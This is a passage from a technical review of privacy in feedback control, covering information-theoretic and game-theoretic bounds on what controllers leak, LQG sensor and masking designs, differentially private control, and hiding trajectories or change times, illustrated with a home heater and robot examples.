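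The basic guarantee covers one published value at a time. To cover a sequence, the designer must treat all the values as a single release and calculate the leakage from them together. The designer must also repeat the calculation for anything computed from the estimate, such as a control action, because a limit that can fail with probability δ may not hold after later processing.

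## Proofs that a useful controller must reveal something

A thermostat can meet every guarantee described so far by ignoring whether anyone is home. The heater then reveals nothing about occupancy, but the household either pays to heat an empty house or sits in the cold. Results from information theory, control and game theory show that a controller must reveal at least a certain amount of information to do its job to a given standard, whatever noise the designer adds.

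### The price of revealing nothing

Let c(x, u) be the cost of taking action u in state x. Zero leakage requires the actions to have the same distribution in every state. Randomising only averages the costs of different actions, so such a controller can do no better than repeat the single best action, with expected cost equal to the minimum over u of E[c(X, u)]. A controller that uses X freely can pick the best action in each state, which lowers the expected cost to E[min over u of c(X, u)]. The difference is the value of acting on the private state, and therefore the extra cost of perfect secrecy. A perfectly secret controller can still react to anything unrelated to X, such as the weather. It may also reduce the extra cost by first changing its surroundings, as when a software agent buys a VPN before it browses.

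The heater makes an error in each hour that it heats an empty house or leaves an occupied one cold. If the house is equally likely to be occupied or empty, perfect secrecy means being wrong half the time. If someone is home 90% of the time, the owner can keep perfect secrecy by leaving the heater on permanently and be wrong only 10% of the time, so secrecy causes far fewer errors in a predictable household.

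Fano's inequality gives the price of everything in between. It limits how often an eavesdropper can guess the state correctly, but the heater's own setting is also a guess, "on" for home and "off" for away. If the heater is wrong in a share D of hours, then

I(X; U) ≥ H(X) − h(D)

When occupied and empty are equally likely, a heater that is right with probability q therefore leaks at least 1 − h(q) bits. The simple random heater that matches occupancy with probability q leaks exactly this much, so no equally accurate design leaks less.

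| Hours in which the heater is wrong | Least leak, home 50% of the time (bits) | Least leak, home 90% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.183 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.388 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.469 |

At even odds, the curve starts flat and ends steep. Raising the heater's accuracy from 50% to 51% requires revealing another 0.0003 bits, while raising it from 99% to 100% requires revealing another 0.081 bits, about 280 times as much.

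When someone is home 90% of the time, the policy that leaks least while being wrong in 5% of hours keeps the heater on in 99.7% of occupied hours and off in 53% of empty ones. Nearly all its mistakes waste fuel instead of leaving someone cold. This policy leaks 0.183 bits. A heater that matches occupancy 95% of the time in both states is wrong equally often but leaks 0.298 bits.

An eavesdropper who copies the heater's decisions is right exactly as often as the heater is. Adding noise can reduce the heater's accuracy, but it cannot raise that accuracy above the eavesdropper's.

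### The part of the leak that encryption cannot remove

In Tanaka and colleagues' cloud system, information about the state X_t can leak through both the client's messages Y_t and the operator's commands U_t. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the directed information from states to commands never exceeds the total leak through the messages, and they give the exact difference.

At step t, the message Y_t leaks I(X_1:t; Y_t | Y_1:t−1, U_1:t−1) and the action U_t leaks I(X_1:t; U_t | U_1:t−1). The surplus S_t = I(X_1:t; Y_1:t | U_1:t) is the information about X_1:t that the messages so far give someone who already knows the actions.

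1. The operator computes U_t from the messages and earlier commands, perhaps with independent random numbers. Someone who has the messages and earlier commands therefore learns nothing more about the states from U_t, and the message's leak does not change if U_t is released with it.
2. Now take someone who knows only the earlier commands and receives all the messages up to step t together with U_t. The total they learn does not depend on the order in which they read them. If they read the earlier messages first, the total is I(X_1:t; Y_1:t−1 | U_1:t−1) plus the message's leak. If they read U_t first, it is the action's leak plus S_t.
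3. The plant produces X_t from X_t−1, U_t−1 and a fresh disturbance, so the earlier messages add nothing about X_t beyond what they reveal about earlier states. This makes I(X_1:t; Y_1:t−1 | U_1:t−1) equal to S_t−1.
4. The message's leak minus the action's leak is therefore S_t − S_t−1. Summed over all steps, everything cancels except the final surplus.

The result is

I(X_1:T → Y_1:T ‖ U_1:T−1) = I(X_1:T → U_1:T) + I(X_1:T; Y_1:T | U_1:T)

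Suppose a sensor sends the exact occupancy to a cloud service, which sets the heater to match it with probability 0.75. The message leaks 1 bit, which is 0.811 bits more than the 0.189 bits the heater's setting reveals anyway.

Encrypting the messages removes the surplus, but anyone who can see the heater still learns the 0.189 bits. Tanaka and colleagues point out that a household using their shared battery can still distort the physical signal, for instance with a small battery of its own. The visible action is then the combined flow of house and battery, and the same identity applies to it.

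For LQG control, Tanaka and colleagues prove that in the best design the messages carry no more information than the commands, so encrypting the messages gains nothing against someone who sees the commands. The client sends a linear function of its state plus Gaussian noise, and the operator runs a Kalman filter and multiplies the estimate by a gain. When the gains are invertible, anyone who sees the commands can calculate the messages from them.

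The leak comes from the need to perform well, not from the identity alone, since a controller that ignores the state has zero directed information from states to actions. The identity fails if the controller has a second source of data, as with the thermostat that sends out noisy readings but uses the exact ones to control the heat.

### Systems that run away without control

Some systems leave the controller no option of doing nothing. Take a scalar plant

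x_t+1 = a·x_t + u_t + w_t

where w_t is a random disturbance with variance W. If |a| is above 1, every deviation grows until the controller corrects it, as happens with a robot balancing on two wheels. To keep the state within bounds, at least log₂|a| bits per step must flow from the state to the actions on average.

The proof tracks H(X_t | U_1:t), the uncertainty about the present state that remains after seeing the actions so far. Multiplying the state by the factor a stretches its distribution, which adds log₂|a| bits. Adding the command u_t changes nothing, because the observer knows it, and adding an independent disturbance cannot lower the uncertainty. So the uncertainty rises by at least log₂|a| bits between one action and the next. But if the variance of the state stays bounded, the uncertainty is bounded above too, since a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given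 variance. Later actions must therefore reveal at least log₂|a| bits about the state per step on average. The argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions.

At a = 2, the minimum is 1 bit per step. A robot whose tilt would grow by 10% every hundredth of a second without control needs at least 0.14 bits per step, or about 14 bits per second. Over an hour, its motors reveal nearly 50,000 bits at that rate.

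Most of those bits concern errors that the plant itself has magnified, so they say little about where it is now. Tanaka and Sandberg (2015), in *SDP-based Joint Sensor and Controller Design for Information-regularized Optimal LQG Control*, give the information in each step for linear sensors with Gaussian noise as half the logarithm of the ratio between the error variance before the new reading and after it. If the variance afterwards settles at P, the variance before the next reading is a²P + W, so the rate R in bits per step is

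R = ½ log₂(a² + W/P), or equivalently P = W / (2^(2R) − a²)

As R falls towards log₂|a|, P grows without limit. The minimum rate therefore sets no upper limit on the eavesdropper's error about the present position. The controller, however, works from the same information as the eavesdropper, so whatever it does, the variance of the next state is at least a²P + W. The table gives the result for a = 2 and W = 1, with a controller that steers towards zero as well as it can.

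| Bits per step | Eavesdropper's typical error about the present state | Plant's typical distance from its target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.15 |

Past states are harder to hide than the present one. Running the plant's equation backwards gives x_t = (x_t+1 − u_t − w_t)/a, and repeating this step expresses x_t in terms of later commands, later disturbances and a distant future state divided by a large power of a. An eavesdropper who knows the later commands then lacks only the disturbances, whose combined variance is W/(a² − 1). For a = 2 and W = 1, this gives a typical error of 0.58 for any state more than a few steps in the past, whichever policy the owner chooses. A design that runs at 1.01 bits per step keeps the present position uncertain by 4.2 units, but ten steps later the eavesdropper can estimate that position to within about 0.6. Noise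 in the readings doesn't help, because it reaches the plant only through commands that the eavesdropper sees. Secretly altering the commands before applying them would help, and Pedram and colleagues recommend doing so for a different reason.

If an unstable plant has no disturbances, the eavesdropper eventually learns its starting position as precisely as they like. A house is stable because its temperature drifts towards the temperature outside, so stabilizing it doesn't require the heater to reveal anything. The heater has to reveal information only to keep the house comfortable.

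Tanaka and Sandberg note that a sensor that reports a continuous state exactly gives infinite information, and a controller that applies u = −Kx to the exact state reveals it just as fully. They also show that the leak from a given linear sensor does not depend on the controller, so responding more gently to the same readings does not reduce it.

### Messages hidden in actions

Information also flows from actions to states, and a controller can use this flow to communicate. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, consider a controller that wants to send a message to someone who can see the state, for example a car that signals through its movements that it is about to park. When both sides see the state exactly, the best method is to calculate the ordinary optimal command and add an independent Gaussian signal s_t that encodes the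 message:

u_t = −K·x_t + s_t

The receiver subtracts the predictable part of each new state and is left with the signal plus the plant's own disturbance. If J* is the lowest possible control cost per step and the controller may spend an extra V, a scalar plant can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + V / (J* + GΨ/B²))

bits per step, where G is the cost of control effort, B is the effect of a command on the state and Ψ is the variance of the disturbance. If effort is free, a 10% rise in control cost buys 0.07 bits per step, or one bit about every 15 steps. Doubling the cost buys half a bit per step.

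These bits are the controller's own message, so they come on top of what the actions reveal about the state. A controller that hides its state by adding Gaussian noise to its commands uses the same formula, with s_t chosen at random, so someone without the code could not tell harmless noise from a stolen password sent by a compromised controller. A limit on what the actions reveal about occupancy does not limit what they reveal about a password stored on the same device.

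### When the eavesdropper is an opponent

The number of bits leaked does not measure how much the leak harms the informed party. Game theorists have measured that harm in payoffs, assuming the eavesdropper uses what they learn against the informed party. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed this theory in the 1960s. In a review of their book on it, Sorin traces part of the work to a 1966 report on gradual disarmament.

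*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents the simplest examples of such games. In one of them, a fair coin selects state a or b, and only player 1 learns which. In every round, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left or Right, and each then sees the other's choice but not the payoff. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the state is a and the choices are Top and Left, or if the state is b and the choices are Bottom and Right. Otherwise neither player wins anything.

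In a single round, player 1 should play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which wins ½ on average. But this reveals the state, so from the second round on, player 2 plays Right after seeing Top and Left after seeing Bottom, and player 1 wins nothing more. If player 1 instead ignores the state and tosses a fair coin every round, player 1 wins ¼ per round on average, whatever player 2 does. The two strategies have the same average total after two rounds, and the coin toss has the higher total from the third round on.

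No cleverer strategy wins more than ¼ per round in the long run. Let p be the probability that player 2 assigns to state a. If player 1 ignores the state, choosing Top with probability 1 − p guarantees

u(p) = p(1 − p)

If player 1 uses the state, p rises after some actions and falls after others, but its average stays the same. Because the curve u bulges upwards, the average of u over the new beliefs is lower than u at the old belief. For example, suppose player 1 plays the better row with probability 0.75 for one round. Player 1 gets 0.375 in that round, but player 2's belief moves to 75% or 25%, where every later round is worth only 0.1875.

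Player 1 also can't keep exploiting small changes in belief. Renault proves that over T rounds, starting from even odds, the average change in belief per round, summed over both states, is at most 1/√T. The extra payoff in a round is at most that round's change in belief, so the average payoff is at most ¼ + 1/√T, or 0.26 over 10,000 rounds.

With other payoffs, player 1 should use the state openly. Suppose player 1 instead loses 1 when the state is a and the choices are Bottom and Right, or when the state is b and the choices are Top and Left. Playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b then avoids every loss, even though player 2 learns the state. If player 1 ignored the state, they would lose ¼ per round on average.

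In a third game, player 2 has three columns, and the payoffs to player 1 are as follows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 picks Middle in state a and Left in state b, and player 1 gets nothing. If player 1 ignores the state, player 2 picks Right, and player 1 gets nothing on average. Player 1's best strategy is to choose a row once, picking Top with probability ¾ in state a and ¼ in state b, and then repeat that row forever. This guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1 per round. The first choice reveals 0.189 bits, the same as the heater with q = 0.75, and repeating the row reveals nothing more.

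Aumann and Maschler's theorem shows that, in all such games, the long-run value is the height at p of the lowest concave curve on or above u. Player 1 reaches this value by releasing the right amount of information at the start. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the analysis to payoffs other than the long-run average.

A household's occupancy changes, so old information goes stale. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games whose state switches at random between two values. Between revelations, player 2's belief drifts back towards the long-run proportions, so player 1 may have reason to use its knowledge of the state repeatedly. For very short rounds, the paper's algorithm finds the beliefs at which player 1 should reveal something and those at which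 it should reveal nothing. In the paper's version of the game with u(p) = p(1 − p), where state b is permanent once it arrives, player 1 should still never use its knowledge.

All these games assume that the opponent gains exactly what the informed player loses. That assumption fits a burglar fairly well, but it fits an advertiser or a nosy neighbour less well, since a person may mind being watched even if the watcher never acts on what they see.

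### Learning from protected data

The players above know the rules of their game, but many controllers must learn which action works best from people's private responses. Protecting those responses slows the learning, and two 2026 papers prove lower bounds on the slowdown.

In the bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. For instance, a heating service might test two schedules and collect comfort ratings. The learner's regret is how much less total reward it gets than if it had always chosen the best action. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit problem with two actions, whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose individual rewards have variance 1. A privacy mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise to each reward before the learner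 sees it. If the released record may carry at most R bits per reward, the noise needs a variance of at least 1/(2^(2R) − 1).

Over 10,000 rounds without privacy, the bound means that no algorithm can keep its regret below about 91 with 95% confidence for every pair of actions. That limit rises to about 253 with a privacy budget of 0.1 bits per reward, and to about 2,450 with a budget of 10 bits for the whole record. With a fixed total budget, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner never gets close to the best action.

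The bound applies only to mechanisms that add independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to every reward, and another mechanism might do better. It also assumes that the eavesdropper sees the noisy rewards as well as the actions, so these figures do not apply to a learner that uses exact rewards and reveals only its actions.

*Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) covers any mechanism that makes each released reward ε-differentially private with respect to the true one. This condition, called local differential privacy, limits how different two environments can look after the release. For small ε, the evidence in each reward shrinks roughly in proportion to ε², and the lower bound on regret grows as 1/ε. With two actions, 10,000 rounds, unit variance and ε = 0.1, the lower bound on average regret over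 the worst 5% of runs is about 386, compared with 32 without privacy. These figures are for a particular hard distribution of environments, which is given to the algorithm in advance. The constants in the bounds may be loose, so the growth with 1/ε is more informative than the exact ratio.

The guarantees in these results cover the rewards that teach the learner. Regret is far higher if the guarantee must also hide the personal details that determine each person's best action. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, cites a 2018 proof by Roshan Shariff and Or Sheffet that ordinary differential privacy then makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The heater shows why regret keeps growing. If its action is ε-differentially private with respect to occupancy and both states are equally likely, it is wrong at least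 1/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 27% of hours at ε = 1. More data about the household cannot reduce this share, because the errors come from hiding whether it is occupied in the present hour.

Joint differential privacy, which exempts each person's own action from the privacy requirement, avoids this result. Sarmasarkar's algorithm for this setting has regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

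## Computed trade-offs in known models

If a designer knows a system's equations and the size of its random disturbances, a computer can often find a policy that leaks the least information possible for a given level of control performance, or comes within a known margin of it. This guarantee holds only for the modeled system, so the computed leak can be wrong if the disturbance level is mistaken or the eavesdropper has an extra sensor.

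### A noisy sensor designed with its controller

Tanaka and colleagues solve the problem for LQG control. They minimise the causally conditioned directed information from the client's states to the readings it sends the cloud operator, subject to a limit on total control cost. The control cost at each step is Q times the squared distance from the target plus R times the squared command. For a plant with one state variable, x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + w_t, where the disturbance w_t has variance W, their method has four steps.

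1. Calculate the control gains K_t as if the operator could see the exact state. The calculation works backwards from the last step and produces S_t, the future cost of a unit of squared deviation. The gain is K_t = −abS_t/(b²S_t + R), and the privacy requirement does not affect it.
2. Choose how uncertain the operator should remain. If the operator's error after reading t has variance P_t, it adds Θ_t·P_t to the control cost, where Θ_t = K_t²(b²S_t + R). The reading discloses half the logarithm of the ratio between the error variance before it and after it. A semidefinite program finds the variances that disclose least within the cost limit. P_t cannot exceed a²P_t−1 + W, the operator's uncertainty with no new reading.
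3. Design a sensor that produces these variances. Its noise variance V_t satisfies 1/V_t = 1/P_t − 1/(a²P_t−1 + W). If P_t is at its upper limit, the client sends nothing.
4. Calculate the gains of the Kalman filter with which the operator estimates the state. The command is K_t times the estimate.

With several state variables, these quantities become matrices, and the sensor may report some combinations of the variables and omit others.

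No other design does better. Earlier work found that this combination of sensor, filter and gain produces the commands that leak least, even among policies with access to the exact state. Any design's messages leak at least as much as its own commands, and in this design they leak no more. Gaussian noise is therefore the best choice here among all distributions.

In the paper's example, a navigation service guides a client to a destination 15 units away in 40 steps. Each step adds a random movement with variance 0.3, and the cost weights are Q = 1 and R = 10. The best design leaks 71.5 bits in total with a cost limit of 24.4 and 15.4 bits with a limit of 31.4, so raising the limit by 29% reduces the leak by 78%.

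The stated parameters do not reproduce the two cost figures, because the 15-unit trip alone would add about 600 to the cost. The proportions are plausible, though. If the same plant runs indefinitely, S settles at 3.70 and Θ at exactly 1, so the average cost per step is 1.11 + P. Cutting the leak from 1.79 bits per step (71.5/40) to 0.385 then raises the average cost from 1.14 to 1.54, or by 35%.

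| Leak per step (bits) | Typical noise in each reading | Operator's typical error about the position | Control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.85 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.95 | 1.42 | 3.13 |

Limiting the leak to one bit per step raises the control cost by only 9% compared with sending exact readings, but tightening the limit from 0.25 bits to 0.1 raises it by another 71%. With no leak at all, the client's system would drift without limit.

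Even with the more private of the paper's two designs, at 0.385 bits per step, the operator can follow a 15-unit trip closely, with a typical error of about 0.65 units. The design mostly hides the small random movements along the way.

The amount of noise also changes over the trip. An error in the last step can affect only one more position, and its weight Θ is 1/11, compared with 1 in the middle of the trip. The client can therefore disclose little or nothing at the end.

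### Masks in both directions

Tanaka and colleagues treat the commands as public, so their measure ignores what the operator can work out from the commands alone. Pedram and colleagues count that too. In their model, the client adds noise of variance n to each reading it sends (the uplink mask) and noise of variance m to each command before applying it (the downlink mask). The operator's command is k times the reading, and the plant has its own disturbance of variance w. If the operator predicts each state with error variance Σ before seeing the reading, the total leak per step in bits is

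½ log₂(1 + Σ/n) + ½ log₂(1 + k²n/(m + w))

The first term is the information the operator gets from the readings. The second is the information that flows back, because the operator knows the commands that drive the plant.

Masking only the uplink fails completely when w is zero, because the second term is then infinite. This is the case of the room whose temperature the operator could calculate from the commands. Masking only the downlink also fails, because the first term is infinite when n is zero.

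More uplink noise can also increase the leak, because part of the noise in a reading returns to the plant through the command, which the operator knows. The table applies the formula to the paper's example, with a = 1, k = −1, w = 0.05 and no downlink mask.

| Uplink noise variance n | Leak through readings (bits per step) | Leak through commands (bits per step) | Total | Operator's typical error about the state |
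|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 0.07 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.044 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.29 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.73 | 1.96 | 0.37 |

The total is smallest at n = 0.044, but the operator's error keeps growing as the noise increases, so it is debatable whether privacy gets worse beyond that point. Mutual information measures how much less uncertain the operator is than someone who knows only the model. Extra noise makes the state wander more, which raises that outsider's uncertainty much more than the operator's, because the operator can follow most of the added wandering. An owner who wants to keep the operator from knowing the temperature to within a quarter of a degree should therefore prefer n = 0.5, although it has the highest total in the table.

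Pedram and colleagues prove that the leak depends on the masking noise only through the ratio n/(m + w), where n is the uplink noise, m is the downlink noise and w is the plant's disturbance. Doubling all three leaves the leak the same and makes control worse. If w is above zero and the designer knows it exactly, adding no downlink noise achieves any given ratio with the least harm to control.

The downlink mask still protects against mistakes about w. If the designer assumes w = 0.05 and chooses n = 0.044, but the true w is 0.005, the leak is 1.89 bits per step instead of 1.19. With a downlink mask of variance 0.05 and an uplink mask of 0.088, the same mistake raises the leak only to 1.25 bits. However, these masks double the variance of the state in normal operation, from 0.094 to 0.188.

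Hayati, van de Wouw and Murguia (2023), in *Infinite Horizon Privacy in Networked Control Systems*, extend two-way masking to systems with several state variables. Their client also multiplies the readings by a matrix before adding noise. The exact problem is not convex, so they minimise an upper bound on the leak. In a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, allowing the control cost to rise by 1.6%, from 4.36 to 4.43, brings the leak very close to zero. The eavesdropper's mean squared error rises from 1.53 to 4.13.

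Hayati and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper knows the plant but not the matrix or the noise levels, and so runs a Kalman filter designed for undistorted signals. These figures do not apply to an eavesdropper who knows the matrix and could correct for it. The reactor is also an easy case, because it is stable and its controller does little. With the published gains, switching off the feedback that regulates the product's concentration would raise the concentration's variance by only about 3%. Hiding a private state degrades control little when that state barely affects what the controller should do.

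### Differential privacy inside the loop

Differentially private controllers can use the same components, but ε and δ set the amount of noise instead of a limit in bits. In *Privacy in Feedback*, Hale, Jones and Leahy (2017) study a group of agents, such as robots, whose shared cost depends on all their states. At each step, every agent adds noise to its state with the Gaussian mechanism and sends the result to a cloud computer. The cloud runs a Kalman filter for the whole group, multiplies the estimate by the ordinary control gain and sends each agent only its own command.

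The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the cloud's uncertainty about the agents' next states, which guarantees a minimum accuracy for the cloud's estimates. It does not bound the control cost, which Hale and colleagues only simulate. The theorem requires that the system magnify deviations only slightly in one step, and the amount allowed shrinks as the noise grows. The paper's two-agent example does not meet this condition if each agent reports its full state and uses a radius of 1.

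An exact formula for the control cost follows from *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*. For a single agent whose target is public, the extra cost per step simplifies to Θ·P, the same term as in the design by Tanaka and colleagues. Any noise level in the navigation example can therefore be described in both bits and differential privacy terms. To get ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05 for whole trajectories within 1 unit of each other, the client needs noise of 2.65 units on each reading. This raises the cost per step from 1.11 to 2.42 and leaks 0.15 bits per step. The design that leaks half a bit per step gives the same ε and δ only for trajectories within 0.29 units of each other.

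In the two-agent simulation, one agent chose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, for which the Gaussian mechanism requires noise of 23.48. Over 200 steps, the cloud's estimate of this agent's path differed greatly from the true path, but the agent stayed close to its desired state. The other agent chose ε = 1 and δ = 0.5, which is a very weak guarantee because δ = 0.5 would allow it to publish its exact state half the time.

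The paper's notation is also inconsistent. The mechanism requires noise with a standard deviation of 23.48, but the algorithm uses this number as the variance. An agent that followed the algorithm literally would add noise with a standard deviation of only 4.8, which corresponds to ε of about 0.5 instead of 0.1.

#### Aggregating before adding noise

If the controller needs only a total, it can achieve the same guarantee with much less noise by having an aggregator sum the signals before adding noise. In *Two-Stage Architecture Optimization for Differentially Private Kalman Filtering*, Degue and Le Ny (2017) estimate the sum of 100 people's signals with ε = ln 3, δ = 0.05 and a radius of 50 for each person. The mean squared error of the estimated sum is about 6,235 when each person adds noise to their own signal, and about 650 when the aggregator adds noise once to the sum. The root mean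 squared error therefore falls from 79 to 25, compared with 10 for a filter with no privacy noise.

In general, the aggregator multiplies the signals by a matrix, adds noise and runs a Kalman filter on the result. A semidefinite program finds the best matrix. Degue and Le Ny prove that some optimal matrix gives every person's signal the same sensitivity. The noise must be large enough for the person with the highest sensitivity, so the aggregator can give everyone else's signals more weight, until their sensitivities match, without adding more noise.

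The paper covers only estimation, but by post-processing its guarantee also holds for a controller that acts on the estimate alone. The guarantee could protect a household whose consumption helps determine a power plant's output, as long as the household trusts the aggregator with its raw signal.

#### When the controller does not know the noise

A client may not want to tell the server how much noise it adds. *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* designs a controller for a server that knows only that the noise is Gaussian or Laplace and that its size is within a certain range. The server minimises the highest expected cost over these possibilities. This problem is intractable, so the paper replaces the set of possible distributions with a larger one containing every distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a chosen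 Gaussian. The new problem is equivalent to minimising the expected value of exp(cost/τ) for a constant τ, which gives extra weight to high-cost outcomes. The resulting controller resembles an ordinary LQG controller, but it is more cautious than the original problem requires.

The example is an unstable plant with two state variables over 20 steps. The paper compares the robust controller with a standard LQG controller in 10,000 simulated runs for each of 12 noise levels of each type. The robust controller has lower worst-case and 95th-percentile costs but a slightly higher average cost. The cost usually rises as the privacy requirement becomes stricter.

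The example uses ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.5. The paper's formula overestimates the noise needed, and an exact calculation shows that the Gaussian noise achieves δ of about 0.03. Keeping the noise level secret adds nothing to this guarantee, which already assumes the eavesdropper knows it. The only definite effect of the secrecy is to make the server's task harder.

#### Several controllers with different goals

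*The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* studies agents with separate costs. The cloud computes a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own policy. Agents add noise to the states and targets they report. The paper proves that adding noise only to the targets cannot lower any agent's cost if every agent's cost weights are non-negative, but can lower an agent's cost if some of its weights are negative, meaning that the agent gains from being far from a target.

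In the simulation, two agents each have a state with two coordinates, and Agent 1 adds noise of variance 1 to each coordinate of its reported target for privacy. Its average cost over 2,000 runs falls from −4.47 to −6.45, mainly because the cost uses the distance to the noisy target instead of the true one. The noise alone adds 2 to the average squared distance, which has a weight of −1 in Agent 1's cost, so it lowers the cost by 2. In a second game with a weight of +1, the same noise raises the cost by about 2, from 6.03 to 8.04. The commands barely move the state in either game, so the cost relative to Agent 1's true target would hardly change. The theorem is correct for the cost it defines, but this example does not show that misleading an opponent helps anyone.

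### Hiding a path by choosing it

A controller can also hide the state through its choice of actions, without adding noise. *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* (Molloy and Nair, 2021) studies systems with finitely many states and actions, where the controller sees the state only through noisy measurements. The eavesdropper sees the same measurements and all the actions. Smoother entropy is the uncertainty about the whole state trajectory that remains after seeing this record. The controller minimises the control cost minus β times the smoother entropy, so β is the most extra control cost it will accept for one more bit of uncertainty.

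Researchers had considered smoother entropy intractable to optimise because it depends on the entire record. POMDP solvers summarise that record as a belief, the probability of each current state given everything seen so far. They need an objective that is a sum over time steps, with each step's contribution depending only on the belief and the action. Smoother entropy has this form because each step contributes two terms, the unpredictability of the next state transition and the information in the next measurement, and both depend on the past only through the belief.

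Solvers also work best when the cost is a concave function of the belief, because a set of flat planes can then approximate the optimal cost as closely as needed. The cost function for hiding a trajectory is concave because the unpredictability term is linear in the belief, and the information from a given sensor is a concave function of the probabilities of the states. Molloy and Nair rearrange the formula so that the cost is also concave when the goal is to make a trajectory easy to track. Their method finds a policy with a known bound on how far it is from optimal. In their simulations, maximising smoother entropy hid trajectories better than the alternatives they tried.

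The robot that chooses between dry floor and ice is an example of how far this goal can differ from minimising the information in the measurements. At each step, the robot ends up in the left or the right lane. On dry floor, which has no camera, it ends up in the lane it steers towards 95% of the time. On ice, it ends up in either lane with equal probability, and a camera identifies the lane correctly 75% of the time.

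| | Dry floor, no camera | Ice, with camera |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of each move (bits) | 0.286 | 1 |
| Information from the camera (bits) | 0 | 0.189 |
| Uncertainty left per step (bits) | 0.286 | 0.811 |
| Chance of guessing all ten lanes | 60% | 6% |

A controller that maximises smoother entropy sends the robot onto the ice as long as the extra control cost per step is less than 0.525β, whereas one that minimises only the information in the measurements would send it across the dry floor.

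In this model, the controller has no information that the eavesdropper lacks. The model therefore doesn't cover a heater whose actions reveal the readings of a private occupancy sensor, unless the designer assumes that the eavesdropper sees those readings too.

### Hiding the moment of a change

The secret may be the time of a change, such as when someone came home. *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* measures how quickly an eavesdropper can detect such a change. For each observation, the eavesdropper calculates the log of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. Let J be the long-run average of this log ratio after the change, in nats. If the eavesdropper accepts one false alarm every N steps on average, the expected detection delay in the worst case is at least about (ln N)/J when N is large. The standard CUSUM method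 achieves this limit by summing the log ratios from whichever past moment makes the total largest, and raising an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The paper defines the level of privacy as 1/J.

Suppose an eavesdropper checks a heater every hour, the checks are independent, and one false alarm per 1,000 hours is acceptable. If the heater matches occupancy 75% of the time, J is ½ ln 3 = 0.55, and the eavesdropper needs about 13 hours to notice that someone has come home. The delay is about 85 hours if the heater matches 60% of the time and about 4 hours if it matches 90% of the time. The formula is only approximate for such short delays.

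When the eavesdropper sees both states and actions, J is the sum of two average Kullback–Leibler divergences, one between the system's behaviour after and before the change, and the other between the new and old policies. The second is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the old one would never take in the same state.

Switching between two different deterministic policies therefore reveals the change. Suppose a thermostat always heats below 18 degrees when the house is empty and below 20 when it is occupied, and never heats otherwise. Anyone who sees that the room is at 19 degrees and the heater is running knows that someone is home. The designer can avoid this by randomising the policies so that each sometimes does what the other would do.

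If the eavesdropper sees only the states, deterministic policies can still give some protection. For example, suppose switching policies shifts the next hour's temperature by 0.1 degrees, and random disturbances are typically 0.3 degrees. Then J is 0.1²/(2 × 0.3²) = 0.056, and the eavesdropper needs about 124 hours to notice the change.

When actions are visible, the controller's most private choice is to use the same policy before and after the change, so that only the change in the system itself can reveal it. The paper finds the best such policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. The unknowns are the fractions of time the system spends in each state taking each action. The program minimises the average divergence between the system's old and new behaviour, subject to the system entering each state as often as it leaves it.

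The problem is harder when the designer also cares about control performance, because the objective then combines reward and privacy and is generally not convex. A solver may therefore stop at a local optimum that is not the global one. The problem becomes convex again if both policies must be the same.

### Noise or choice

If the eavesdropper sees the commands, adding noise to the measurements can hide the state only up to a limit. On dry floor, the robot's route has 0.286 bits of uncertainty per step without any measurements, so noisier measurements cannot raise the uncertainty above that. The robot can exceed this limit by driving on ice or by secretly altering its commands before applying them, as with a downlink mask. Both make its movements less predictable to someone who knows the commands.

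In a linear system with a constant level of disturbance, the choice of actions affects neither how unpredictable the state is nor how much information a given sensor leaks. LQG designers therefore have to hide the state with masks. If the terrain is uneven or camera coverage is patchy, designers can also hide the state through the choice of route.

The Gaussian mechanism's guarantee needs no model of the plant, but protection by choice of route depends on estimates of how slippery the ice is and how accurate the camera is. If the camera is right 95% of the time instead of 75%, the uncertainty on ice falls from 0.811 bits per step to 0.286, the same as on dry floor, and the robot has taken the slippery route without gaining any privacy.

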